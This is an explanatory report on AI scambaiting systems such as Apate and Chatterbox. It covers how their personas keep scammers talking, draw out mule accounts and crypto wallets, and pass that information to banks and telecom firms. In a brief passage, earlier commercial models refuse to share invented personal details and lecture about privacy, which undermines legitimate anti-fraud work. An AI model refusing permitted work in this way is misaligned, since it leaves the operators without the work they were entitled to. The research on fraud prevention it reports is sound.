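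The longest exchange with any of the programs lasted 21 days, measured from the scammer's first email to their last. The scammer may have spent only a few minutes on each email, so days of email cannot be compared with minutes on the phone, when the scammer can do little else.

In a second experiment in early 2023, Chen and colleagues had two servers independently approach the same 374 scammers. Of the 92 who answered at least one server, 27 corresponded with both, so these scammers evidently either didn't notice the resemblance between the two or didn't mind it. Bajaj and Edwards (2023), in *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, used a stronger model because poor text had so often ended GPT-Neo's conversations.

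### What the Macquarie simulations measured

A language model can write fluently and still misjudge the moment, for example by mentioning its bank card before the scammer has asked for money. Wood and colleagues therefore tested whether software could follow a scam script during a call. Their classifiers scored between 85% and 95% at recognizing which of four types of scam was being used from the scammer's first remark alone, and 92% to 98% after five or six remarks. The software was less reliable at locating the exact stage of the script. It was right 47% to 59% of the time, depending on the scam, or 70% to 91% if the stage just before or after also counted. This would often be enough to warn a bot that a request for payment was close. But the researchers used only calls they already knew to be scams of these four types, and real calls are more varied.

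*Bot Wars Evolved* then tested the conversation itself. It used 3,200 dialogues, 100 for each combination of four victim models, two scammer models and four types of scam. The researchers limited each dialogue to 50 turns and each reply to 30 words, which is close to the length of human baiters' remarks.

GPT-4 rated how natural the replies were on a scale from 1 to 3. The victims scored between 2.84 and 3, and those played by GPT-4 itself averaged 2.99. A model's rating of its own writing is weak evidence that a scammer would believe it. The study's findings on length also conflict. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, has the most sustained engagement in the abstract, but GPT-4 does in the analysis. Most of the percentages for the victims' age and sex are multiples of ten, as they would be with ten dialogues per combination, so parts of the analysis probably used far fewer dialogues than the total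 suggests.

*Game of Phones*, published in October 2026, added a way for the bot to choose its tactics. Before each reply, the model picks one of ten, including delay, technical difficulty, counter-questioning and false information. It bases the choice on the results of the last 20 games as well as the current one. The researchers score each turn from the scammer's point of view:

*U* = 1/(1 − *F*) + 5*I* − 5*t*/50 + *W*

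Here *F* is the share of the victim's card details that the scammer has obtained so far, *I* measures other personal information, *t* is the turn number, and *W* is a bonus for ending the game by getting all the details (100) or hanging up early (15). The bot's score is the negative of this score. Half the card details add only 2 points and three-quarters add 4, since an incomplete card is nearly useless. The last detail earns the bonus of 100, so a scammer who has almost all of them has a strong reason to stay.

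The researchers used the average scores to calculate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. The best mixture for DeepSeek's bot was 72% counter-questioning, and the bot used 70%. GPT-4's bot should have given false information 54% of the time but did so only 14% of the time. Delay made up between 12% and 29% of each model's best mixture.

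The next table compares the dialogue lengths with those from the earlier study. In the YouTube calls, one remark from each side took about 21 seconds in total, which gives a rough way to convert the lengths into minutes.

| Model | Average turns, 2025 study | Average turns, 2026 study | 2026 length at the pace of human baiting calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 35 | About 12 minutes |
| Mixtral | 21 | 29 | About 10 minutes |
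| DeepSeek | 23 | 42 | About 15 minutes |

The gains for Mixtral and DeepSeek are not clear evidence that choosing tactics works. The 2026 team estimated the earlier averages from a chart, and the later test used a larger version of Mixtral and gave the scammers different instructions. The team also reports that far fewer bots gave away complete card details, down from 49% to 13% for DeepSeek. But the earlier percentages match the share of dialogues in which the victim revealed any financial information, so the earlier and later figures measure different things.

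Some of the new numbers are also inconsistent. A game ends when the scammer has the full details, hangs up or reaches turn 50. In Mixtral's 100 games, the scammer got the full details in 24 and hung up in at most two, since hang-ups made up less than 0.1% of the scammer's choices. At least 74 games should therefore have lasted 50 turns each, or 3,700 turns in total, but the paper reports only 2,900 for all 100 games.

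The simulation by Basta and colleagues also does not model the scammer's changing belief about whether the victim is genuine. A bot that answers most remarks with a question may do well against the simulated scammer but badly against a person who becomes suspicious. They acknowledge that tests with human scammers are still needed. The models they used were old by October 2026, so newer ones may well write more convincing replies.

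### How the act fails

Many calls end before a persona has any effect. Some open with a recorded prompt to press a key, as Vice notes, and a bot that can only talk never reaches a human. The longest conversation in TPG's pilot lasted 54 minutes, according to 张, but the average was about half a minute. A hang-up after a few seconds is hard to interpret because the scammer may have recognized the bot, disliked a slow answer or heard nothing promising.

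Once a bot made of recordings gets past the opening, the main danger is repetition. Five of Lenny's callers noticed the repetition and said that something was wrong. A language model can avoid repeating exact words, but it may give the same excuse in different words. It can also copy the scammer's mistakes. In the email experiment, GPT-Neo tended to misspell more words after a scammer had misspelled one, and its writing gradually got worse.

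Training can also cause failures. GPT-Neo, trained on emails from human baiters, some of them hostile, occasionally insulted a scammer and ended the conversation. Developers train commercial models to be careful with personal data and fraud, but a scammer has little reason to keep talking to a victim who never reveals anything. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Mixtral blanked out personal details and inserted its own reasoning steps into the dialogue, which would have sounded like nonsense to a scammer. GPT-3.5 gave away at most 0.4 invented personal details per conversation on average, compared with 0.5 to 2.2 for human baiters.

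The instructions in *Game of Phones* guard against several of these failures. The model must never reveal that it is an AI, lecture about security or privacy, or suggest ending the call. If the scammer's words don't come through, it must politely ask the scammer to repeat them. These rules make a lapse less likely but can't rule one out, and a single lecture about protecting one's password would probably end the call.

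Scammers can also test a victim deliberately. Several of Lenny's callers shouted at him to stop or clapped their hands, but he kept talking. A modern bot that listens while it speaks should pass that test. It can also answer an unexpected question, which no set of recordings could do reliably. But a scammer could ask something the persona should find difficult. An 80-year-old who claims not to understand a web browser but answers a technical question instantly and correctly would be easier to recognize as a bot than one who asked to hear the question again.

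## Getting scammers to reveal accounts, wallets and websites

When a victim is about to pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, the scammer has to say which account or wallet to use. A caller who wants a card number or gift card codes doesn't have to name an account, so a bot probably won't get one, though it may still get a website or a callback number.

Revealing an account is risky for the scammer. It is often a mule account, which is a bank account, usually in a third person's name, that criminals use to move stolen money. If the bank closes it, the scammer has to find another. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scammer who gives an account to a bot may lose the account, but one who drops a real victim out of caution loses a payment. The scammer therefore has a reason to hold the account back until the victim seems ready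 to pay.

### When each detail appears

*Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) investigated job scams and shows the usual order in which scammers reveal their contacts, websites and wallets. A "recruiter" sends a text promising $250 to $500 a day, then passes the victim to a "trainer" on WhatsApp or Telegram, which reveals a second phone number or username. The trainer supplies a referral code and a website where the victim rates products and watches fake earnings grow. To withdraw the earnings, the victim must first deposit cryptocurrency. The site's "customer support" provides a wallet address only at this stage.

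*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) measured how soon scammers shared links and payment details in long text scams, in which a stranger builds a friendship or romance over days or weeks before mentioning money. Links came first, after a median of 24 messages. Email addresses, typically for payment services such as PayPal and Zelle, came after about 60 messages, Cash App accounts after 70 and crypto wallets after 74. Email scams can move much faster. In those studied in *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025), scammers who gave an account did so after a median of eight turns.

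Calls in TPG's pilot averaged about half a minute, so most probably ended long before the payment stage. Even a call that short can reveal which organization the scammer is impersonating.

### How a bot asks for an account

Spokoyny and colleagues instructed their bot, Chatterbox, to get scammers to reveal their payment details. Its personas are keen to make money but new to digital payments. When the scammer proposes an investment, the bot asks to start small. Once the scammer names a payment method, the bot politely asks for the exact wallet address, username or phone number. A real victim would need the same information to pay, so the question does little to expose the bot.

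The bot then says the payment didn't work, giving an excuse such as a forgotten password or an app deleted to free up space. The victim still seems willing to pay and the problem seems only technical, so the scammer has good reason to offer another account. Chatterbox can repeat the excuse with each new payment method. It refuses gift cards, because bank and crypto transfers are easier to trace.

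Chatterbox uses a similar trick when the scammer wants to move to another messaging app. It doesn't agree until the scammer has listed several apps and given a username or number for at least one. It then insists on WhatsApp, the only such app it can use, and asks for the scammer's number instead of giving its own.

A single scammer can supply many accounts this way. In *Flipping the script on pig butchering*, the British security company Netcraft describes its 2024 experiment with AI personas. One scammer, who promised to unlock an inheritance of more than $5 million, named 17 accounts at 12 financial institutions over more than 250 messages. Another had given over a dozen accounts by the time the conversation turned to insults. The scammer later came back to ask for gift cards and supplied another bank account when the persona couldn't get one. In interviews by Alsyefi and colleagues, one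 human baiter recalled collecting about 73 bank accounts from one scammer.

These cases show that keeping a scammer talking after they reveal the first account can still help a bank. The scammer may reveal more accounts if the bot gives them a reason to.

In job scams, the bot also has to use the scammer's website. Pitumpe and Rahmati had software register with the scammer's referral code, take screenshots of the tasks and payment pages, and find the site's support chat. The software then asked support for a wallet address, as the scammers tell their victims to do.

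### Finding the details in a conversation

Software can pick out many details by their format. Chatterbox, for example, searches each message for strings of digits that look like a phone number. Wallet addresses and links also have recognizable formats. A bank account number is harder to identify because it may look like any other number, so the software must also use the surrounding words.

Some scammers put their payment details in images, which a text search can't read. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to approach people selling illicit video chats on Telegram. They found 41.9% of the payment details inside images, such as QR codes, and needed text-recognition software to extract them. By contrast, only 14 of the 18,797 messages in the email study by Siadati and colleagues had an attachment. Chatterbox captions images and transcribes voice messages,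 but it processes only the first frame of a video, so it would miss an account shown later.

One misheard digit makes an account number useless, so a bot on a phone call can ask for the number twice and compare the transcriptions.

### From first contact to an account

Siadati and colleagues followed the whole process in the largest of these email samples, 154 days of correspondence from an operating scambaiting platform. The platform had used ChatGPT to write as ten invented people to 2,638 email addresses, which its operators had collected from spam traps and other scambaiting platforms. Siadati also works for a security company, Cybera Global.

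| Stage | Number | Share of all addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacted | 2,638 | 100% |
| Scammer replied | 1,285 | 48.7% |
| Conversation ran to more than five messages | About 834 | 32% |
| Scammer disclosed an account | 466 | 17.7% |

A conversation could succeed without reaching the third stage, since 30% of the disclosures came within five turns. The 466 successes are a count of conversations. The number of different accounts may not be the same, because one conversation may have revealed several accounts and two may have revealed the same one.

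The disclosure rate is the share of conversations in which the scammer reveals at least one useful detail, so it depends on what counts as a conversation. The researchers' main figure is 31.74% of the scammers who replied. But 466 disclosures from 1,285 scammers who replied would be 36%. The 31.74% is right only if 1,468 scammers replied, which is the number left after subtracting the 1,170 silent addresses the paper mentions elsewhere. The count of successes also varies, with 509 in one passage and only 33 in another. The 17.7% figure is safer because it doesn't depend on how many scammers replied, though it still relies on the count of 466.

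### Why many conversations never start

About half of the addresses that sent no reply in the email study were already inactive. Scammers abandon accounts quickly, so a bot that writes to an address from an old spam message may be too late. Excluding the inactive addresses, roughly 23% of the remaining scammers disclosed an account.

The length of the first message may matter too. First messages that got no reply averaged 551 characters, while those that got one averaged 226. Very short messages did poorly, though, and those of 301 to 500 characters had the highest reply rate, at 54%. The researchers didn't assign message lengths at random, so something else about the long messages may have put scammers off.

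Pitumpe and Rahmati ran into similar problems with phone numbers. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they tried to contact 7,028 numbers, nearly all from public reports of job scams. They could not start a conversation with 1,944 of them. Of these, 693 belonged to phones that were switched off, 692 were landlines, and 141 were unreachable because WhatsApp's rules stop business accounts from writing first to strangers. Another 3,183 apparently received the message but never answered. The people using the remaining 1,901 replied, although they had never written to the researchers' numbers. They evidently send so many messages that they don't keep track of whom they have contacted.

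Chatterbox avoids dead addresses by waiting for scammers to write first. Its 37 personas have profiles on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, where software likes and reposts popular content to make the personas visible. During seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact. Team members decided which ones to answer, and the bot conversed with 568. In a system like this, the time people have to review messages can limit the number of conversations more than the supply of scammers does.

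### Automatic replies and replies a person approves

For 120 days, the email platform sent the model's replies unedited after a person checked each one for safety. For another 34 days, people could edit the replies. Siadati and colleagues report a disclosure rate among scammers who replied of 30.9% without editing and 34.0% with it.

This advantage probably doesn't exist. As a share of all addresses contacted, the disclosure rate was 17.8% without editing (332 disclosures) and 17.3% with it (134). The paper's own table lists 891 replies in the unedited mode, which would make the disclosure rate per reply 37% without editing, higher than the rate with it.

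Editing may have sped up disclosures, which took an average of 3.8 days and 9.1 turns with it, compared with 8.9 days and 10.8 turns without it. But the median was 3.2 days with editing and 3.3 days overall, so the typical case hardly changed. The edited mode also ran for a much shorter period, which left less time for very slow disclosures, and the platform's instructions to the model changed over the five months.

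The editors seem to have trusted the model fairly often, but the figures conflict. By the main count, they sent 1,905 of its 2,760 suggestions (69%) unchanged. A breakdown by size of edit implies only about 42%, and the researchers write that people adopted fewer than half without change.

Other teams also kept people involved. The Chatterbox team approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer, then checked in after every ten further messages from the scammer, or sooner if the scammer asked for a selfie or wanted to switch apps. Yao and colleagues reviewed every message, and Pitumpe and Rahmati stepped in when a reply sounded artificial. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how a bot performs unsupervised, and people could hardly review each of Apate's 2.5 million conversations. The model is cheap by comparison. Chatterbox's cost $72.61 in a month.

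### What the other field studies found

Spokoyny and colleagues analysed only the Chatterbox conversations that had at least ten turns, which averaged 44 messages over about eight days. The longest had 487 messages over 46 days.

| Detail revealed | All conversations | Conversations that moved to WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 9.4% | 21.5% |
| Email address | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Image with payment or other scam details | 4.1% | 11.6% |
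| Cash App account | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Crypto wallet | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Any detail of this kind | 16.9% | 36.9% |

Moving to WhatsApp may not have caused the higher rates. More committed scammers were probably more likely both to move and to carry on until the request for money. Some conversations also stopped because the system couldn't continue them. Personas with the same first name shared a WhatsApp account, so a second Alex couldn't follow a scammer there if the scammer already knew the first.

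The bot also couldn't make calls or videos, though it could send a prepared selfie, which scammers requested in 20% of conversations. Some scammers used "alaye", a word that Nigerian scammers use to recognize one another and avoid wasting time. The bot replied that it didn't know the word, which was a believable answer from a victim and may have helped. Earlier versions based on OpenAI's models did worse, because they refused to share invented personal details and wrote so stiffly that some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI.

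Two of the study's authors, Spokoyny and Vogler, now sell this kind of information. They founded the San Francisco start-up BeeSafe AI with the security researcher Ariana Mirian, according to *BeeSafe AI*, a profile published by its investor Y Combinator. The company says it has held tens of thousands of conversations and found thousands of mule accounts, but it gives no disclosure rate. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reports that in August 2026 Mirian told a security conference about more than 1,000 conversations in which the request for money came after about 60 exchanges. This is close to the timing in the 2025 paper.

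Pitumpe and Rahmati collected 471 wallet addresses, 354 of them distinct, but don't say how many scammers supplied them. If each address came from a different scammer, 25% of those who replied gave one, which is 6.7% of all the numbers contacted. The true shares are lower if some scammers gave several.

Yao and colleagues obtained payment details at by far the highest rate. Of 53 sellers, 30 revealed a way to pay, 15 never answered and eight ended the conversation. But these sellers advertise a paid service, and customers expect to be told how to pay. A scammer who spends weeks pretending to be a friend has much more to conceal. The researchers treat the 30 successes as evidence that the model passed for a person, but a seller might send payment details to anyone who asks.

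Netcraft reported in 2024 that one in six conversations with scammers revealed at least one bank account. This older result comes from the company selling the service. Netcraft later advertised more than 50,000 "points of actionable financial threat intelligence" on its product page, without explaining what counts as a point.

| Study | What counts as a success | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
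| Siadati and colleagues | A mule account | 17.7% | Email addresses contacted |
| Netcraft | A bank account | About 17% | Conversations |
| Spokoyny and colleagues | Any payment detail, link, address or phone number | 16.9% | Conversations of at least ten turns |
| Pitumpe and Rahmati | A crypto wallet | At most 6.7% | Phone numbers contacted |
| Yao and colleagues | Any way to pay | 57% | Confirmed sellers |

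Three of the rates are close to 17%, but only by coincidence. The first includes addresses that never replied, while the third excludes short conversations and counts a link alone as a success.

None of these rates can be applied to Apate. Lacsina reports October 2026 figures for conversations and time, but not for details obtained. The studies involved written messages, whereas many of Apate's conversations are short phone calls.

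### Asking early or waiting

A bot that asks for an account at once may get it sooner or may frighten the scammer away. Satyam and colleagues examined this choice with a mathematical model. They treat the conversation as a game of up to 25 turns in which the scammer keeps revising an estimate, *p*, of the chance that the victim is real. If a real victim would give a certain reply with probability *v* and a bot would give it with probability *b*, the new estimate is

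*vp* / (*vp* + *b*(1 − *p*))

In the model's standard setting, 30% of the people a scammer contacts are bots, so *p*, the scammer's estimate that a contact is a real victim, starts at 70%. If a bot is twice as likely as a real victim to ask for the account number early, the estimate falls to 54% after the first request and 37% after the second. At some point it is low enough that the scammer does better to leave.

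The researchers compared a bot that pushes for details with one that waits for the scammer to bring them up. They simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting, of which about 600 involved a bot.

| Scammer's ability to detect bots (0 to 1) | Disclosure rate if the bot pushes | Disclosure rate if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.4% |

Pushing more than doubles the disclosure rate when scammers are poor at detecting bots, but even a modest ability to detect them removes the advantage. With about 600 conversations, the small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. In a separate comparison, a bot that pushed got details from 33.1% of persistent scammers but only 9.9% of cautious ones, who left at the first signs of trouble.

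The researchers, three of whom wrote the email study, adjusted two of the model's costs to fit that study's data and assumed most of the other values, so these percentages are not forecasts. The researchers also assumed that asking for details looks suspicious, so the model can't show whether it does.

The email study suggests that a direct question often does no harm. The platform's messages repeatedly used phrases such as "let me know where to send the money", and hundreds of scammers answered. Scammers probably expect the question once they have mentioned a payment, though it would seem odd earlier. A bot can therefore wait for the request for money and then ask directly. Reusing the same wording in many conversations is risky, though, because scammers who compare messages could learn to recognize it.

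In the same study, successful conversations averaged 23 messages and unsuccessful ones averaged seven. This doesn't show that longer conversations cause disclosures, since a scammer who intends to name an account will keep writing, and some kept writing after they had named one. To test whether length matters, a platform would have to choose at random which bots ask for account details early and which wait.

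Collecting payment details and wasting scammers' time conflict most clearly once the bot has a scammer's account details. Yao and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the seller revealed a way to pay, and Pitumpe and Rahmati stopped replying once they had a wallet address. About 89% of the job scammers then gave up within a day. Stopping early collects details efficiently but wastes little of the scammers' time. Netcraft's personas kept going and got more accounts and longer conversations, though the bot had to send more messages.

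### Checking what the scammer said

BeeSafe calls its information "verified" because it comes directly from attackers, but this shows only that a scammer supplied it. A scammer who suspects a bot could make up an account number or give an uninvolved person's, and a bank that acted on it might freeze an innocent customer's money.

Software can first check whether an account number or wallet address is correctly formed. European account numbers in the IBAN format and Bitcoin addresses contain extra characters calculated from the rest, so a mistyped or carelessly invented one will usually fail the check. Passing it doesn't show who owns the account or wallet.

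Asking a scammer for a wallet address more than once is less useful than it seems. When Pitumpe and Rahmati asked the same scammer several times, they got a different address each time, and the scammer said each was valid for only 30 minutes. The addresses may all have been genuine, but a warning about any one of them could soon be out of date.

Repetition across different conversations is better evidence that an account is real. One Ethereum address appeared nine times in the job scam data, and two scammers inventing addresses would be very unlikely to produce the same one. But several scammers may share an account that belongs to a payment service with honest customers.

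Anyone can also look up the payments a cryptocurrency wallet has received. The 354 wallets had taken in about $12.3 million, nearly all of it in Ethereum, and one had received more than $2 million. Pitumpe and Rahmati left out transfers between the wallets and payments that seemed to have been refunded. They treat the rest as victims' losses, but the public record doesn't show why each person paid, so some of the money could have come from other business, particularly in the wallets with thousands of transactions.

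Websites need checking too. Some of the links that scammers sent to Chatterbox led to real cryptocurrency exchanges, such as Binance, which a customer would not want to block. In the job scams, one address showed a maintenance page and then, on each reload, sent the visitor to a different scam site. A program that visited only once might have recorded only the harmless maintenance page.

Bank payments aren't public, so only the bank can see whether money from strangers is arriving and quickly leaving. Netcraft points out that even a genuine mule account may belong to someone whom criminals tricked or coerced, or whose identity they stole. Siadati and colleagues write that the platform promptly shared its findings with financial institutions and the authorities, but they don't report how many of the accounts the banks confirmed.

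## Turning the information into blocked payments and calls

An account number in a transcript helps protect people only once a bank acts on it. *Цифровой лохотрон наоборот* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of a WIRED article, reports that Apate had counted more than 250,000 items of scam intelligence by October 2026. That is about one item for every ten conversations. One conversation can produce several items, so this ratio doesn't show how often scammers disclosed information. The total also includes both bank accounts and web addresses, and may count the same account more than once.

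### One mule account, step by step

Commonwealth Bank feeds Apate's information into its scam controls but does not reveal how. The following example, with invented figures, therefore reconstructs how a bank could use one account number.

A scammer posing as a bank's fraud team tells a bot that its savings are at risk and must go to a "safe account". The scammer reads out an account number and a BSB, the six-digit code that identifies an Australian bank and branch. The bot asks the scammer to repeat both. Software extracts the digits, compares the two readings and stores the result with the time, the account name and the script the scammer was following.

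The software then gives the account a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that scammers use it. Suppose 75% of the accounts scammers name once are genuine mule accounts, which is odds of 3 to 1. Another scammer then names the same account to a different bot. If this is 20 times as likely with a genuine mule account as with an invented or uninvolved one, the odds rise to 60 to 1, or about 98%. This assumes the two scammers are unconnected. If one person made both calls, the second report would be much weaker evidence.

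Once the score is high enough, the bank gets an alert, ideally with the relevant part of the transcript so an analyst can check it. If the bank holds the account, its staff can see whether the account is new, takes in money from strangers and sends it on within minutes. They can then freeze the account, which stops payments to it from every bank. If another bank holds the account, they can see only their own customers' payments to it, but they can put it on a watch list and tell the other bank.

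Now suppose that a real customer tries to send $8,000 to the account. The bank can show a warning, hold the payment while staff phone the customer, or block it. Let *q* be the chance that the payment is part of a scam, *L* the amount, *r* the share of such losses that the action prevents, and *C* the cost to a customer whose payment is innocent. The expected benefit of acting is

*qrL* − (1 − *q*)*C*

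With the assumed values below, the best action changes as *q* rises.

| Action | Share of losses prevented (*r*) | Cost to an innocent customer (*C*) | Best choice when *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 20% | $2 | 0.12% to 1.2% |
| Hold | 70% | $50 | 1.2% to 18% |
| Block | 95% | $500 | Above 18% |

A bank can therefore justify a warning on weak evidence, but needs much stronger evidence to block a payment. It also can't use the account's confidence score as *q*, because the holder of a mule account may receive honest payments too, such as a flatmate's rent. The circumstances of a payment help to distinguish honest payments from scams. CommBank's *Collaboration is our best defence against scammers* describes a tool that looks for customers making transfers while on the phone, and reports that it is particularly good at catching scams that use remote access. A first payment to a listed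 account in the middle of a long call would be far more suspicious than a small monthly one. Banks will sometimes hold or block honest payments, so they also need a quick way for innocent customers to object.

### Phone numbers and fake websites

Scammers can spoof the number they call from, but a number they ask victims to call back has to reach them. A telecom firm can block its customers from calling that number and ask the carrier that supplied it to disconnect it.

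CommBank says the contents of scam text messages it passed to Optus, an Australian telecom firm, helped Optus's Call Stop system block more than 470,000 scams that impersonated banks. Getting another carrier to act can be harder. According to Information Age, Vodafone complained to the authorities more than 160 times about scam calls it had traced to a single carrier, without effect.

When a scammer sends a link, software can open the page and compare it with the website of the brand it imitates. The bank can then ask the hosting company to remove the page. It can also report the address to the organizations that maintain browsers' lists of dangerous sites. A listing protects people whichever bank they use. In the meantime, a telecom firm can block the address on its own network. The scammer can put the same page at a new address within hours, so software also needs to search for copies.

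### How quickly the details go out of date

If half the remaining details go out of use every *h* hours, the share still in use after a delay of *d* hours is 2^(−*d*/*h*). The table shows the effect of the delay for three assumed half-lives.

| Half of the details go out of use within | Still in use after an hour | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 94% | 25% | Less than 0.01% |
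| 2 days | 99% | 71% | 9% |
| 2 weeks | Over 99% | 95% | 71% |

There is little evidence on how quickly this information goes out of date. Job scammers told Pitumpe and Rahmati that their wallet addresses expire after 30 minutes. If that is true, a bank or exchange that received new alerts once an hour would learn of most addresses after they had expired. But the scammers may have invented the deadline to hurry their victims, and one address in the same data appeared repeatedly.

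Bank accounts probably last longer than crypto wallets, because a scammer can create a wallet in seconds for free but has to open, buy or borrow a bank account in somebody's name. A victim's report may also reach the bank days later than a bot's, or never.

### What Commonwealth Bank and TPG report

Macquarie University announced the pilot with Commonwealth Bank and Apate in August 2024. The federal government helped fund it. According to the university's *Australia's First AI-Powered Pilot Program to Disrupt Phone Scams*, the pilot was meant to help the bank's security teams detect threats early and turn scammers' tactics against them.

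In June 2025 CommBank announced that it had expanded the programme. It said Apate's bots now sent information in "near real-time" to the bank's scam controls, where it helped to generate "alerts and blocks". Asian Banking & Finance's *CBA deploys AI bot army to study scam attacks* reports 10,000 voice bots and 2,500 message bots. The bank's announcement does not give the number of alerts, the number of payments it stopped or the money it saved. It also does not define "near real-time", which could mean seconds or hours.

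The bank's specialized Pollen Team also manages AI agents that lure scammers into conversation. CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* reports more than 350,000 spoken and written interactions since the unit started the previous year. If the agents are Apate's bots, these interactions account for up to 14% of Apate's 2.5 million conversations. The bank says the information can be used to block further scams, but it doesn't report how many have been blocked.

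Apate is a small part of CommBank's work against scams. The bank says it spent more than A$900 million in the 2025 financial year on protection against fraud, scams, cyber threats and financial crime (CommBank, 2026). Apate has raised less than 2% of that amount from investors in total. The bank also says AI helped to cut customers' fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. Apate's bots were only one of several uses of AI, so it is unclear how much they contributed. It is also unclear how much they contributed to the 76% fall in scam losses that press reports mention alongside Apate.

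Amelia Limbrick of TPG told Niesche that the bots' conversations also help Vodafone better understand where scammers are, what they are trying to do and which companies they impersonate. This can help a telecom firm recognize new campaigns.

### The 22 foiled scams

In October 2026 several articles reported that an unnamed Australian bank had foiled 22 scams with Apate's help, but they differ on how. 杨 (2026), crediting TechCrunch, writes in *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报* that the bank used Apate's data. 紫牛新闻 reported a day later that bots that place calls disrupted the scams. The two articles probably draw on the same statement by Apate.

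Neither article explains what counts as one scam. Twenty-two is very few for a bank if a scam means an attempt to cheat one customer, but if it means an operation with its own website, phone numbers and accounts, each might have been cheating hundreds of people. The mention of outgoing calls makes the second meaning somewhat more likely, since a bot would probably ring a number that scammers had advertised, for instance on a fake investment site. But "disrupted" could mean anything from removing one website to putting the whole operation out of business, and many scammers could return under another name. Without the bank's name, the dates or the sums involved, outsiders can't check the claim.

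### Why institutions pay

Apate's sales argument is about timing. Co-founder Brad Joffe told 紫牛新闻 that when a telecom firm blocks a number, the scammer switches to another, and that by the time a bank is monitoring the transaction, the scammer has already reached the customer. Apate has not disclosed its revenue or contract prices, according to 张, so it is not known how much banks pay for its information.

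A bank's willingness to pay also depends on who bears the loss. In the example of the $8,000 payment, the formula counted the customer's whole loss. If the bank bore only half and ignored the rest, it would block the payment only once *q* reached 31%, instead of 18%. If it bore none, it would have no direct financial reason to intervene, although it might still do so to keep its customers' trust.

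Britain's reimbursement rule has made this cost explicit since October 2024. It initially covered claims of up to £85,000 and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. The receiving bank therefore also has a financial reason to find mule accounts among its customers.

Australia instead requires banks, telecom firms and some digital platforms to take measures against scams, under the Scams Prevention Framework that Parliament approved in February 2025. A victim may be entitled to compensation if a firm did not have the required controls (GASA, *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*). Firms also face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, argues that many victims still bear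 losses that other countries' schemes would reimburse. The government has since proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000 (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The framework has six principles: governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response. Corrs Chambers Westgarth explains that the competition regulator, the ACCC, oversees the whole framework and the digital platforms, while ASIC supervises the banks and ACMA supervises the telecom firms. Under the reporting principle, a firm with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is using its service for a scam must report this to the ACCC, which can pass the information to other firms. An account number that a bot obtained could well provide such grounds.

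These duties do not apply yet.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2026 | The designation of the first sectors took effect |
| 1 September 2026 | Firms had to belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles disputes with customers |
| 31 March 2027 | Most duties begin |
| By the end of 2027 | The government expects the remaining duties to begin |

HSF Kramer (2026) gives the first date, and ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* gives the others. The government confirmed the March date in the Treasury (2026) statement announcing the designation. The detailed codes for each industry were still in draft in the middle of the year, and the code for banks will start after March if the government registers it late. Delays are plausible, because the national audit office (ANAO) reports that Treasury had identified 15 major and 16 minor delays in its preparations by March 2026.

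Commonwealth Bank and TPG began working with Apate well before they had any duty under the framework, though existing law already carried some risk. Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that ASIC has obtained a penalty of A$35 million from a bank for failings in scam prevention. Buying information about scams may also create a risk, because a bank that ignored an alert would find it harder to defend itself than one that never knew about the scam.

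### How banks share information

Australian banks already share information about scams voluntarily. In 2023 they agreed on the Scam-Safe Accord, a set of commitments covering both large banks and small customer-owned ones. The smaller banks were still promoting it in August 2026 with free public information sessions (Martin, 2026, *Scam fight gets personal as mutual banks host free sessions*).

Under the accord, banks share details through the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, which the industry set up for this purpose. One of its systems, the Fraud Reporting Exchange, lets a victim's bank quickly notify the bank that received the money, so that bank can freeze whatever is left. The process usually starts after a customer has paid. A bot's alert could start it earlier, when there is an account to examine but no stolen money to recover.

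Banks and telecom firms also share directly with one another. CommBank and Vodafone exchange information about scam texts in near real time. CommBank says Apate's information goes to its own controls and to a wider network of organizations, but it does not say whether other banks receive the account numbers. If only one bank is alerted to an account at a competitor, it can protect only its own customers until the competitor acts.

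### Where the chain breaks

Many alerts will never stop a payment. Suppose 70 of every 100 accounts in the alerts are new to the bank, and scammers still use 60% of those when the alerts arrive. If the bank's customers later try to pay into 10% of the accounts still in use, the bank will have a chance to stop payments to only about four of the original 100. Sharing the alerts with more banks would raise the 10% figure.

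If a bank already knows about an account from a victim, a bot's report adds little beyond confirmation. The number of accounts that a bank first heard of from a bot and then confirmed would be a more useful figure than 250,000 items. None of Apate's customers has published such a figure.

An Australian bank also can't freeze an account abroad. It can refuse to send money there, but the foreign bank may be slow to respond. The Australian framework doesn't initially cover crypto exchanges, although Mondaq lists cryptocurrency providers among the sectors the government may add later. A bank can still stop a customer's transfer to an exchange if it looks suspicious, but once the customer has bought cryptocurrency and sent it to a scammer's wallet, the bank can't get it back.

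Joffe's objection to blocking phone numbers also applies to accounts, because a scammer can switch those too. If a scammer uses a different account for every victim, no real customer will try to pay into the one the scammer gave the bot, so putting it on a watch list achieves nothing. Freezing it still helps a little, because the scammer loses an account that could have received a later payment and has to replace it.

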